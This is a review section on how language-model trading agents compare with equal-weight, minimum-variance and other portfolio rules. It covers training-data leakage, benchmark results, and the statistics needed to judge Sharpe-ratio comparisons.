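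## Do language-model agents beat the rules?

Agents built on large language models do not consistently beat an equal-weight portfolio in published tests. There is less evidence on how they compare with the two classical rules, because few tests include minimum variance and none of the main ones includes a plain mean-variance rule.

A large language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions. Unlike the reinforcement-learning agents of the previous section, most language-model agents have not been trained by trading in a simulated market. Instead, a program prompts the model for portfolio weights, giving it recent prices, current holdings and often news, and turns its text answer into trades. Some systems divide the work among several copies of a model. For example, several copies may act as analysts and each write a report, while another acts as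 manager and sets the weights.

The prompt sets the agent's goal, for example by describing a cautious investor with a limit on losses. The same prompt can produce different portfolios, because the model usually picks each word at random from several likely ones. Researchers therefore need repeated runs, just as they need several seeds for a reinforcement-learning agent.

### When the model may know the outcome

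A model's training text includes market news and commentary up to a date called its knowledge cutoff. In a backtest on earlier years, the model may have memorised what happened next, a problem researchers call leakage. Showing the model only data from before each decision keeps future prices out of the prompt, but does not remove what the model memorised in training.

In a July 2026 test, JPMorgan's strategists built eight agents on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents sorted markets into regimes such as stagflation and chose their allocation to suit the regime, according to EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation*. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) reports that all eight beat both a 60/40 portfolio (60% shares and 40% bonds) and the bank's own rules-based model.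 The best agent earned 0.7 percentage points a year more than 60/40 with lower volatility, according to 李's *AI基金经理更厉害？*.

The simulation covered the previous twenty years, including the crashes of 2008 and 2020, which are described in any recent model's training data. *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the researchers could not rule out that the agents had in effect cheated. The strategists themselves warned that the results do not prove AI can consistently beat the market.

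In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied leakage by hiding share codes and dates from trading agents. The agents traded shares in the CSI300, an index of 300 large mainland Chinese shares, and the only market data they saw were prices, trading volumes and figures derived from them. In one version, the agents also saw the real share codes and dates. In another, a program replaced the codes and dates with aliases but left the numbers unchanged.

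With real share codes, the model Step-3.5-Flash justified one purchase by calling the company a "liquor leader" and another by citing the share's jump on 18 October. Neither fact was in the data. With aliases, it wrote only about returns, volatility and rankings. When ten models tried to identify the shares and dates behind the aliases, even the best got both approximately right in only 1.5% of cases.

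Replacing real company names with aliases had little effect on returns, and a model can remember a company without remembering its future share price. When Step-3.5-Flash could look up market data with research tools, its median return was −2.1% with real names and −1.8% with aliases. This comparison used one model and ten periods of about two months each, so it does not rule out a larger effect for other models or periods.

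In *MemTrial*, Wu, Cai and Wang (2026) found more direct evidence of memory. Given only a date, the models they tested could recall how asset classes performed in the following month if that month came before their training cutoff, but could hardly do so for later months. But hiding the dates did not remove an agent's lead over the equal-weight portfolio in months before the cutoff, so recall of dated returns may not have caused that lead.

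Training on text about a period does not guarantee a good score either. Jianing Hou, Yuting Song and Kun Gao tested eleven configurations on the years 2021 to 2025 in *Benchmarking LLM Trading Agents on Multimodal Financial Data*. According to McMurray's *Claude has the best sharpe ratio in AI*, teams of agents could buy or short seven large technology shares, or hold cash, for one week each month. An equal split of the seven shares over the same weeks returned 3.56% a year. Only three configurations earned more, even before trading costs, and the best earned 4.65%. The configuration that used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lost money, although the model's training text probably covers most of those years.

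The Sharpe ratios in that study averaged 0.27, and Claude had the highest, at 0.72. McMurray compares these with the 1.5 or more that hedge funds look for in traders, but the agents were in the market for only about a quarter of the time. If weekly returns are independent, holding the same shares for a quarter of the year cuts the average return to a quarter and the standard deviation to a half, which halves the Sharpe ratio. The equal split is a fairer benchmark because it had the same restriction.

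A live test avoids leakage because the model must decide before anyone knows the outcome. A backtest that starts after the model's knowledge cutoff also avoids leakage, provided that researchers know the cutoff. *FinCutBench* (2026) measures where a model's financial knowledge ends. Live tests and such backtests leave little data because the usable history starts again with each new model's later cutoff. Aliases allow longer tests but rule out news, which is one of the main reasons to use a language model.

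### Ten models in four market periods

*PORTBENCH* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) makes the broadest comparison with classical rules. The benchmark contains 183 market data series from 2015 to 2025 in six asset classes: shares, bonds, commodities, cryptocurrencies, real estate and cash equivalents. On each trading date, the model first assesses the state of the market, then uses that assessment to produce signals for individual assets, and finally sets the portfolio weights. A program carries out the trades with fixed costs and records the results.

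Ten models managed portfolios for conservative, balanced and aggressive imaginary clients. They traded monthly in 2024 and weekly in three more turbulent periods. That makes 120 combinations of model, client and period. The six classical benchmarks were equal weight, 60/40, minimum variance, two forms of risk parity (which gives less money to riskier assets), and Black–Litterman, a method related to mean-variance that blends prior estimates of returns with an investor's views.

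The models had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal weight in 65 of the 120 cases, or 54.2%. The share varied greatly between periods:

| Period | Market | Cases in which the model beat equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | volatile | 90% |
| 2020 | crash and recovery | 77% |
| 2022 | long decline | 0% |
| 2024 | rising | 50% |

The 120 cases are far from independent, because the thirty portfolios in each period faced the same market and tended to win or lose together. The result is closer to four observations than to 120, and the total of 54.2% would change considerably if another bear market replaced the volatile period of 2015–16.

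Equal weight had similar Sharpe ratios in 2020 and 2022, at −0.60 and −0.54. The models' average fell from 0.07 to −1.28, so it dropped from above equal weight to below it because the models' own portfolios did worse. All ten models date from 2026, so their training data probably covered the 2022 decline, yet none of them beat equal weight that year. In 2024 their average was 0.71, the same as equal weight's.

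Negative Sharpe ratios are hard to rank. A portfolio with an excess return of −10% and a standard deviation of 10% has a ratio of −1. One with an excess return of −12% and a standard deviation of 20% has a ratio of −0.6, which looks better although the portfolio lost more and took more risk. This happened in 2022, when five models had higher ratios with the aggressive client than with the conservative one, but four of the five had lower returns and larger drawdowns with the aggressive client.

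The other baselines were easier to beat in 2024. The models beat 60/40 in 24 of 30 cases and minimum variance in all 30, although minimum variance had a ratio far below zero. They beat equal weight in three of ten cases for the conservative client and seven of ten for the aggressive one. Part of this difference may be because the baselines did not adapt to the client. A model that had to keep the conservative client's money mostly in safer assets was compared with an equal-weight portfolio that had no such limit.

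The scores were so close in 2024 partly because the portfolios were similar. On average, moving 31% of the money would have turned a model's portfolio into the equal-weight one. Portfolios that differed more from equal weight tended to have higher Sharpe ratios relative to it, but also higher volatility and drawdown.

### Many holdings, little diversification

The models can do the arithmetic of portfolio choice when given the numbers. In a separate set of questions from Zhao and colleagues, six of the ten models scored perfectly on splitting money between two assets with known statistics. No model scored above 0.52 out of 1 on predicting returns. Doing well on the questions did not mean managing money well. GLM-5.1 came seventh on the questions but first in the benchmark's score for the whole decision process, while Kimi-K2.6 came last on the questions and fourth on the decision process.

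The models also made little use of correlations in their own portfolios. In 2024 they held 73 assets on average, but they put extra money into assets that moved together. The researchers reweighted each portfolio equally within each asset class, keeping the same assets and the same amount in each class. This reduced estimated volatility by 8.5% on average, and volatility fell in 271 of 330 decisions. About three quarters of the reduction in variance came from lower covariance between assets, which the minimum-variance rule takes into account when it sets weights.

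The benchmark's stress test checks whether a portfolio stays within the client's limit on maximum drawdown during the China shock of 2015, the COVID crash of 2020 and the decline of 2022. In 2024, when markets were calm, all ten models stayed within the limits of all three clients. In the stress periods, every model broke the conservative client's limit at least once. Nine models stayed within the balanced client's limit in all three periods, and all ten stayed within the aggressive client's limit.

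DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the one model that failed for the balanced client. It had the smallest drawdown of the ten models in 2024, at 6.56%, so an investor looking for the safest model on that record would have chosen it. But in the COVID period it had the largest drawdown, at 22.19%.

### What agents learn from their own trades

Some language-model agents are designed to improve with experience. After each decision, the agent writes a short lesson and stores it. Later it retrieves the lessons that best match the current market and adds them to its prompt. To decide which lessons to rely on, many systems score each one by the profit or loss that followed its use.

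Wu and colleagues show that credit based on profit mostly reflects the market. Suppose a useful lesson adds 0.2 percentage points to the return in a month when the market falls, so portfolios that use it lose 3.9% and those that don't lose 4.1%. Suppose also that a harmful lesson lowers the return by 0.2 points in a rising month, so portfolios that use it gain 4.9% and those that don't gain 5.1%. The useful lesson is then credited with −3.9 and the harmful one with +4.9, so the agent learns to trust the wrong lesson.

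In the three real markets studied, the correlation between this credit and the performance of an equal-weight portfolio was between 0.91 and 0.97, but its correlation with what the lesson had actually changed was only between −0.03 and 0.11.

Their agent, MemTrial, measures the change directly. On each date it retrieves four lessons and writes eight drafts of the same decision, each using a different combination of the lessons. Each lesson appears in four of the drafts. Once the outcome is known, the program scores each lesson by taking the average result of the drafts with it and subtracting the average of those without it. All eight drafts faced the same market, so the market's movement cancels out. In the example, the useful lesson now gets +0.2 and the harmful one −0.2.

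A single date gives a very noisy estimate, so the program pools results across dates and similar lessons. It acts on the estimates only after they have predicted results on dates it had not used. Until then, it holds a mix that starts at 90% equal weight and 10% average draft, and it adjusts the mix as evidence accumulates.

The table gives the Sharpe ratios for a balanced investor. The first test uses 99 assets from PortBench in 2023 and 2024, the second uses four shares and cash over about seven months from October 2020, and the third uses five asset classes from 2020 to 2026.

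| Strategy | 99 assets | Four shares | Five asset classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 1.77 | 2.87 | 1.22 |
| Minimum variance | 1.19 | 1.47 | 4.19 |
| Language model without memory | 1.47 | 2.24 | 1.11 |
| Best of four existing memory agents | 1.61 | 2.43 | 1.10 |
| MemTrial | 1.77 | 2.86 | 1.14 |

The existing memory agents all trailed equal weight on PortBench and on the four shares. Wu and colleagues scored the strategies by return minus a penalty for variance, and the best of these agents scored 15% to 38% below equal weight, depending on the set-up. Minimum variance scored even lower.

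The minimum-variance portfolio's Sharpe ratio of 4.19 is probably not comparable with those elsewhere in the literature. The portfolio earned 19% over almost six years, roughly what Treasury bills paid, so its excess return must have been close to zero. A ratio this high suggests that the calculation did not subtract the riskless return.

MemTrial's strong results on real markets do not show that it learned anything useful about them. In the first two tests, it used its lessons for at most 0.6% of decisions and otherwise stayed close to equal weight. Every other language-model method came within 1% of it when given the same blend. When the researchers planted lessons of known quality in a partly artificial market, MemTrial identified the good ones and beat all 14 other methods. Its method of assigning credit therefore works, but the lessons from real markets rarely helped on later dates.

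### Results after the knowledge cutoff

The test with five asset classes continues for 21 months after the June 2024 knowledge cutoff of its main model, GPT-4.1 mini. Before the cutoff, the model without memory beat equal weight by 0.08 percentage points a month, and afterwards it trailed by the same amount. Leakage would produce this pattern, but so could luck. Five of the six models with published cutoffs trailed equal weight after their cutoffs.

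*CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026) reports a longer comparison designed to avoid leakage. Five models each managed a portfolio of large US shares from June 2025 to June 2026, trading every two weeks and paying realistic costs. Four had training cutoffs before the test, and the fifth had a cutoff in the month the test began. In one set-up, a committee of agents made each decision and a risk officer checked it. In the other, a single agent worked alone.

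Four models completed the test as committees, with average Sharpe ratios between 2.31 and 3.21 over five runs each. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 had a ratio of 2.29. The five single agents had Sharpe ratios between 1.20 and 1.92. Only one committee beat the fund's 27% return. Qu and Chen conclude that the agents beat defensive portfolios such as bonds and 60/40, but do not clearly beat the index.

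A fifth committee had the highest Sharpe ratio in the study, 9.82, but completed only 5 of its 26 trading rounds. Its model kept calling the same analysis tools until it ran out of space for a decision.

The researchers also tested one of the committees without news, economic data, memory and the portfolio optimiser. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.26 higher on average, well within the variation between repeated runs. The limits on the portfolio stayed in place, and they may have reduced the committee's risk more than its analysis did. The test also covered only one year, in which the market rose, and news and economic data may matter more in a crisis.

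Trading costs are another reason to treat older results with care. Qu and Chen cite a review of 77 studies of language-model trading, in which only one of the nineteen main studies with a full trading loop reported an explicit cost model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites similar problems with leakage and with short test periods in rising markets.

### Exposure to the market, or skill?

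*NEXTFUND* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) reports results for eight models under a live protocol. Each model managed $100,000 in seven large companies in each of three markets: the United States, mainland China and Hong Kong. All eight lost money on US shares in the first quarter of 2026 and made money on them in the second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.5-Flash had the two largest losses in the first quarter, but the third-highest and highest returns, respectively, in the second.

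This reversal would occur if those two models simply kept more money in shares. Their first-quarter volatility was about 16.5%, compared with 5% for Kimi-K2.6, which lost the least. Comparing each model with an equal split of the seven shares would show how much of its result came from the market, but the main comparison ranks the models only against each other.

The comparison showed that models can agree about the market and still trade differently. Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.5-Flash reached the same judgement about a share in 93% of the sampled cases, but chose the same action only 36% of the time. Kimi-K2.6 mostly held its positions, while Qwen3.5-Flash bought and sold frequently.

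Zhu and colleagues had ten models trade Chinese shares from January 2024 to April 2026 in their test with disguised names. Five models returned more than the CSI300's 36.9%, and the best returned 85.3%. To separate market exposure from stock selection, the researchers split each portfolio's daily return into three parts: what shares earned in common, what the portfolio's style earned (for example, from favouring recent winners), and a remainder that reflects the choice of individual shares.

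Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest return, with average contributions of 41.8 percentage points from the market, 29.2 from style and −0.7 from selection. Selection was negative for nine of the ten models and only 0.2 points for the other, Claude Opus 4.7. Choosing a style that does well may take some skill, but an investor can get the same exposure from a simple rule. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a benchmark designed to exclude future information, states the same conclusion in its title, where beta is return from exposure to the market and alpha is what remains.

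The study also compared the language models with conventional machine-learning systems trained on share prices up to 2022. The highest Sharpe ratio among the language models was 1.15, while five of the eight conventional systems in the main results had ratios between 1.29 and 2.02. Training on the task therefore appears to have helped.

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a live account trading with simulated money returned 34.5% between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4% for an S&P 500 fund, but had a larger maximum drawdown. The system was designed to use language-model analysts, but during this period the account ran on fixed fallback rules that favoured recent winners, so its return is not evidence about language models. The researchers tested the versions with working analysts only on past data.

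### The missing opponents

The tests differ widely in the strategies they use as opponents:

| Test | Equal weight | Minimum variance | Mean-variance | Other opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | yes | yes | no | 60/40, risk parity, Black–Litterman |
| Wu and colleagues | yes | yes | no | other language-model agents |
| Qu and Chen | yes | no | no | index fund, bonds, 60/40, risk parity, momentum |
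| Hou, Song and Gao | yes | no | no | none reported |
| Zhu and colleagues | no | no | no | CSI300, conventional machine learning |
| Li and colleagues | no | no | no | none |
| JPMorgan | no | no | no | 60/40, the bank's own model |

Equal weight is the most useful of these benchmarks, since it was also hard to beat in the reinforcement-learning tests. The lack of a mean-variance benchmark matters most in the study by Qu and Chen, where the full committee could use a mean-variance optimiser as one of its tools. Running that optimiser alone, with the same limits and costs, would show whether the language model improved on its results.

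## How much data does a Sharpe comparison need?

Telling two strategies apart by their Sharpe ratios usually takes decades of data, unless their returns are highly correlated. Few tests of trading agents cover more than ten years, and many tests of language-model agents cover about one. Each measured ratio has a standard error because a different period would have given a different ratio, even if the statistical properties of the strategy and the market had stayed the same.

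### The error in a single ratio

Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived the standard error under several assumptions about returns, the simplest being that they are independent and normally distributed. Let S be the Sharpe ratio per period and n the number of periods. The average return, measured in standard deviations, has a typical error of 1/√n. The estimated standard deviation has a typical error of 1/√(2n) of its own value, which shifts the ratio by S/√(2n). These two errors are independent, so their squares add up:

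standard error = √[(1 + S²/2) / n].

S is small for daily or monthly returns, so the second term hardly matters. Annualizing the ratio multiplies its error by the square root of the number of periods in a year, so the annualized error is roughly one over the square root of the number of years of data.

| Length of test | Standard error of the annual ratio | 95% interval around a measured ratio of 1 |
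|---|---|---|
| 12 trading days | 4.6 | −8.0 to 10.0 |
| 82 trading days | 1.75 | −2.4 to 4.4 |
| 1 year | 1.00 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| 10 years | 0.32 | 0.4 to 1.6 |

Using daily instead of monthly returns barely narrows these intervals. For an annual ratio of 1, it reduces the standard error by about 2%.

Real data give similar figures. The slides *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* calculate a 95% interval of 0.37 to 1.64 for the stock market's Sharpe ratio from 2011 to 2020. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* found a median 95% interval width of 3.9 across 26 runs of language-model agents, most about a year long. The formula gives the same width for one year of data.

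Returns that are not normally distributed need a correction. Skewness is negative when extreme losses are larger or more frequent than extreme gains, and excess kurtosis is positive when extreme returns of either kind are more common than in a normal distribution. The corrected formula is

standard error = √[(1 − skewness × S + (excess kurtosis + 2)/4 × S²) / n].

Negative skewness increases the error in an estimated Sharpe ratio because a crash lowers the average return and raises the standard deviation, which both reduce the ratio. A sample without a crash overstates the average return and understates the standard deviation.

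The correction is often small for daily data. The agents of Sood and colleagues had a skewness of −0.41 and a kurtosis of 2.7, which would increase the standard error by about 2%. The correction matters more for strategies with steady gains and occasional large losses. With a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.5, a skewness of −2 and an excess kurtosis of 8, it raises the standard error of the annual ratio after ten years from 0.34 to 0.51. The skewness and kurtosis come from the same sample as the ratio, so the correction cannot account for a type of crash that the sample does not contain.

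Positive correlation between monthly returns also increases the error. If the correlation between consecutive months' returns is 0.2 and fades geometrically over longer gaps, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio annualized with √12 is about 22% larger than the simple formula gives.

### Comparing two strategies on the same dates

An agent and a portfolio rule tested on the same dates share much of their luck. If the market does unusually well, both ratios tend to rise, and the shared part cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. For modest ratios, with ρ as the correlation between the two strategies' returns, the standard error of the gap between their annual ratios is about

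√[2(1 − ρ) / years].

This is a simplified version of a test that Jobson and Korkie published in 1981 and Memmel corrected in 2003. If returns are normal and independent over time, the full variance of the gap between the per-period Sharpe ratios is [2(1 − ρ) + ½(S_A² + S_B² − 2ρ²S_A S_B)]/n.

Suppose the gap is 0.3 and the correlation is 0.8. After ten years, the standard error is √(0.4/10) = 0.2, so the gap is only 1.5 standard errors. It reaches two standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, after 4 × 0.4 / 0.3² ≈ 18 years. The table gives the years needed for other gaps and correlations.

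| Gap in annual Sharpe ratio | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | 400 | 160 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 89 | 44 | 18 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 16 | 6.4 | 1.6 |

Even these figures are optimistic. If the true gap is 0.3, the measured gap will be below 0.3 about half the time, so an 18-year test has about an even chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, the test would need about 35 years. A high correlation between the strategies shortens the test, but it usually also means that they hold similar portfolios, which makes a large gap less likely.

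In Qu and Chen's one-year test, the best committee of language-model agents that finished had a Sharpe ratio 0.92 higher than the index fund's. If the committee's and fund's returns had a correlation of 0.8, that lead would be about 1.5 standard errors, before correcting for picking the best of four committees.

Ledoit and Wolf (2008), in *Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio*, showed that the Jobson-Korkie test finds false differences too often when extreme returns are common or when returns depend on earlier ones. They simulated 120 periods for pairs of strategies with equal true Sharpe ratios, so a 5% test should have found a difference in 5% of cases. The test did so with normally distributed returns, but the rate rose to 10.7% when extreme returns were more frequent and to 14.5% when returns also depended on earlier ones.

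The simulated strategies behind those two figures had a Sharpe ratio of about 1 per period. With monthly data, that would be about 3.5 a year, far above most ratios in agent studies. In a more realistic case, with weekly returns, an annual ratio of about 0.9, and alternating calm and turbulent periods, the test gave false alarms just over 7% of the time.

Ledoit and Wolf recommend a bootstrap, which estimates the error by resampling the data. The bootstrap draws blocks of consecutive dates at random, keeping both strategies' returns for each date together, until the new series is as long as the original. It then recalculates the gap and its standard error, and repeats the whole process thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how large a gap chance could produce. In the simulations, this method had a false alarm rate between 4.8% and 5.7%.

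The choice of test can change the conclusion. Two mutual funds had monthly Sharpe ratios of 0.108 and 0.011 from 1994 to 2003. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the true ratios were equal, was 3.9% with the older test and 9.2% with the bootstrap. For two hedge funds, one of which had monthly returns that depended strongly on one another, the p-value was 1.0% with the older test and 29.4% with the bootstrap.

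### A gap of 0.49 over ten years

Sood and colleagues reported average Sharpe ratios of 1.17 for their agents and 0.68 for the mean-variance rule over ten yearly tests, but they gave no standard error or significance test. The simplified formula still applies, because the average of ten independent yearly ratios has about the same standard error as a single ten-year ratio. Its result depends on the correlation between the agents' returns and the rule's, which they also did not report.

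| Correlation | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 3.5 |

The lead is significant only if the correlation between the two strategies' returns is above about 0.7. The correlation may well be that high, since both strategies held the same eleven US sectors without short sales. But both could also move into cash, and a rule that estimates average returns from 60 days of data may put most of the portfolio into a few sectors, which would lower the correlation.

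The paper also reports that the agents had the higher ratio in "virtually every year". If that means nine years out of ten, agents that were only as good as the rule would do at least that well about 1% of the time. Such a regular lead would also be unlikely if the correlation were low. The agents' advantage over this version of the rule was therefore probably not just luck. Publishing the daily returns of both strategies would let anyone run the bootstrap and settle the question.

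### The best of fifty

These calculations assume that the researcher chose the strategies before seeing the results. But researchers often try many versions of an agent and report the best one, which scored highest partly by luck.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how large this effect is when none of the versions has any skill. In a one-year test, each version's measured ratio is then roughly a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For N independent versions, the expected highest ratio is approximately

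0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(eN)),

where z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, and e is about 2.718. The result is 1.57 for ten versions. For fifty it is 2.28, slightly above the exact value of 2.25. A researcher who tests fifty worthless strategies for a year can therefore expect to find one with a ratio that most fund managers would envy.

The expected best Sharpe ratio is inversely proportional to the square root of the test's length, so over ten years the best of fifty would average about 0.7. Bailey and colleagues use this relationship to calculate a minimum backtest length. With five years of data, a researcher who tries more than 45 independent versions should expect the best to have a ratio above 1 even if all are worthless.

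Versions of the same agent are rarely independent, which reduces the effect. If every pair of fifty versions has a correlation of 0.9, the best Sharpe ratio in a one-year test is expected to beat the average by about 0.7, compared with 2.25 if the versions were independent. That is still larger than most gaps between agents and portfolio rules.

Testing on later data does not solve the problem if the researcher returns to the same test period after every change. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results over the following six months. This prevents selection on the test data, but an annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of returns has a standard error of about 1.4.

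### The probabilistic and deflated Sharpe ratios

Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, combined the measured ratio and its standard error into one number, the probabilistic Sharpe ratio. In a long enough test, the measured ratio is approximately normally distributed around the true one. If the true ratio were equal to some threshold S*, the probability of measuring a value below the observed ratio S would be

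probabilistic Sharpe ratio = Φ[(S − S*) / standard error],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the standard error includes the correction for skewness and kurtosis. With a threshold of zero, a value of 0.95 means that a strategy with no skill would have scored lower 95% of the time. Solving the formula for the number of periods gives the minimum track record length. A strategy with a measured annual ratio of 0.5 needs about 11 years to reach 0.95.

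*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) adapts this measure to selection. The deflated ratio uses the same formula but replaces the zero threshold with the Sharpe ratio expected from the best of N worthless strategies. That threshold is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all versions tried, multiplied by the expression above for the best of N.

Suppose a researcher tests fifty versions on three years of daily data. The best has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5, and the standard deviation of the ratios across versions is 0.5. The standard error of the best ratio is about 0.58, so its probabilistic Sharpe ratio against zero is Φ(1.5/0.58), or 99.5%. The deflated Sharpe ratio replaces zero with a threshold of 0.5 × 2.28 = 1.14, which gives Φ(0.36/0.58), or 73%, so a result that looked conclusive is only weak evidence. If the daily returns also have a skewness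 of −1 and an excess kurtosis of 10, the deflated figure falls only to 72%, so in this case selection matters far more than the shape of the returns.

The calculation requires the number of versions tried, which Bailey and colleagues say analysts rarely report. That number should include versions abandoned early, and a group of correlated versions should count as a smaller number of independent ones. Nobody can count how many other teams have tried ideas on the same popular US shares.

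The probabilistic Sharpe ratio formula gives the probability that a strategy whose true ratio equals the threshold would score lower than the observed ratio. The name "probabilistic" is also easy to misread. For example, the documentation of *deflated_sharpe_ratio*, a function in the fynance software library, wrongly describes its result as the probability that the strategy's edge survives the multiple tests. The probability that a strategy has skill also depends on how common skill is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 strategies have skill, and half of those pass a test, along with 5% of the rest. Then 50 skilled and 45 unskilled strategies pass, so 47% of those that pass have no skill.

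*How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, a 2025 working paper by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, addresses this problem with methods that estimate the rate of false discoveries. The published article, *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (2026), also gives an approximate formula for the distribution of the measured ratio when returns are non-normal and dependent over time. Ledoit and Wolf had written in 2008 that no simple formula existed for general dependent returns. The methods were more reliable than the classical tests in the article's simulations, but they still require long records and an honest count of trials.

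### Choosing settings on the test set

*Attention-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Portfolio Optimization* (Xue and Ye, 2025) is an example of selection in an agent study. Xue and Ye trained three reinforcement-learning algorithms on S&P 500 shares and tested them from January 2020 to August 2025. They then trained each agent further with eight combinations of settings and reported the best, "selected by Sharpe on the test set". They should have made this choice on the 2017 to 2019 validation period that the paper also describes.

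PPO's ratio rose from 0.730 to 0.776, compared with 0.656 for an equal-weight portfolio bought at the start and held. These ratios use total returns, without subtracting the riskless return. Xue and Ye attribute the improvement to better settings, but luck could explain it. If all eight settings were equally good and their returns had correlations of 0.99, we would still expect the best to beat the average by about 0.06 over this period, more than the reported gain of 0.046.

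Selection did not help the other two algorithms, whose best tuned versions had Sharpe ratios of 0.689 and 0.683, slightly below the untuned 0.698 and 0.696. Selection therefore has little effect on this study's conclusions. A larger problem is that even PPO's original lead of 0.074 over the equal-weight portfolio would be significant only if the correlation between the two were above about 0.996. All three algorithms also used a single seed.

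### Random validation days

A validation set protects against this kind of selection only if it is really separate. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* reported a test in which it often was not. In the underlying study, *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) asked language-model agents to write and train programs that predict returns on futures, which are contracts to trade an asset at a later date. They hid the dates and the names of the contracts.

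The score was a rank correlation, not a Sharpe ratio. It measured how well the predicted order of the contracts matched the order of their volatility-adjusted returns over the next 20 trading days. Each agent reported a score on validation data it had set aside itself, and the researchers then scored the same program on four later years of data.

In 26 of the 28 runs where the agent chose its validation days at random, the reported score was more than 0.2 above the later one. That is a large gap, since typical later scores were only a little above 0.1. The 20-day returns from two neighbouring days share 19 of their 20 days, and the input data are nearly identical too. Training on Monday and Wednesday therefore gives a program most of the information it needs to predict Tuesday's 20-day return.

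The 115 runs that validated on a later period were much more accurate, with a median reported score 0.009 below the later score. When the instructions required a gap between the training and validation periods, no agent overstated its score by more than 0.049. Several agents detected the overlap and kept neighbouring days apart without being told to.

The same risk applies to portfolio agents whose inputs cover long windows. Choosing settings by performance on randomly selected days can favour an agent that has memorised its training data, and its advantage will disappear on later dates. Testing on a later period would expose the problem, provided the researcher does not then use that period to choose settings again.

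### More seeds or more history?

Training more agents with different seeds reduces only the error due to luck in training, because all the agents face the same prices. If σ_market is the standard deviation due to the market and σ_seed the standard deviation between seeds, the average score of K agents has a standard error of

√(σ_market² + σ_seed²/K).

In a one-year test, σ_market is about 1. If σ_seed is 0.3, the standard error is 1.04 with one seed, 1.01 with five and 1.00 with a hundred. With one seed and a four-year test, it is 0.58. Comparing the agents with a rule on the same dates reduces the market's part of the error, but adding seeds does not reduce what remains of that part.

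Judging a training method still requires several seeds. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, two runs of the same model that differed only in their seed had returns 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in the 2026 test were 8.7 points apart, so a ranking from single runs would have been unreliable. Returns also depended on the market. With names and dates disguised, GPT-5.6 Luna's runs gained 7.8% on average in the rising market of 2026 and lost 3.7% in the falling market of 2022.

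The study partly accounts for this by grouping its 91 runs into 18 combinations of model and period before estimating the uncertainty of their average, which avoids treating repeated runs as independent evidence. However, the six models in each period shared the same market, so the study covers only three market histories.

Bencsik and colleagues show how misleading a single period can be, even when many agents are tested on it. In a practice period before the four test years, 96% of about 180 valid runs had negative scores, yet 98% had positive scores in all four later years. Someone who saw only the practice period could have trained thousands more agents and become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

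Earlier decades and other countries can provide more data, but old markets may differ from today's and world markets often fall together. For language models, leakage from training text limits how far back a clean test can go. The bootstrap cannot substitute for more history, because it only resamples events that already happened.

Another option is to simulate the future. *FORESIGHT-9* (2026) tests agents in nine invented futures that branch from the same starting point, each with its own economic events and asset prices. A regularly rebalanced equal-weight portfolio and a rule that gives less money to more volatile assets each beat 31 of the 36 agent runs. Simulated futures can reveal weaknesses that a test on one historical path would miss. But these futures are stress scenarios written by researchers, so an agent's average score across them does not estimate its Sharpe ratio in the real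 market.

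## Which losses does the Sharpe ratio fail to register?

A backtest's Sharpe ratio and its standard error reflect only the losses that occurred during the test, so they don't account for a crash that the strategy risked but avoided by luck. Even when the losses are in the data, a portfolio that lost more can have a higher ratio than one that lost less, and a large gain can lower the ratio. These problems can arise even if nobody designed the agent to exploit the score.

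### A crash in one month out of a hundred

Each month, a hypothetical strategy has a 1% chance of losing 50%. Otherwise, it earns an average excess return of 1% with a standard deviation of 1%. Its true average excess return is 0.99 × 1% − 0.01 × 50%, or 0.49% a month. The crashes raise the true standard deviation from 1% to about 5.2%, so the true Sharpe ratio is about 0.095 a month, or 0.33 a year.

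A five-year test contains 60 months, and the probability that none of them is a crash is 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%.

| Crashes in the five-year test | Probability | Typical annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 3.5 |
| One | 33% | 0.1 |
| Two or more | 12% | below zero |

Hardly any test produces a ratio near the true 0.33. The most likely result is about ten times too high, and the usual error formula makes it look precise. With a monthly ratio of 1 and 60 months of data, the formula gives a 95% interval of 2.4 to 4.5 for the annual ratio. Correcting for skewness does not help, because returns in the crash-free months have no skewness, although the true skewness is about −9. A researcher would need about 25 years of data to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

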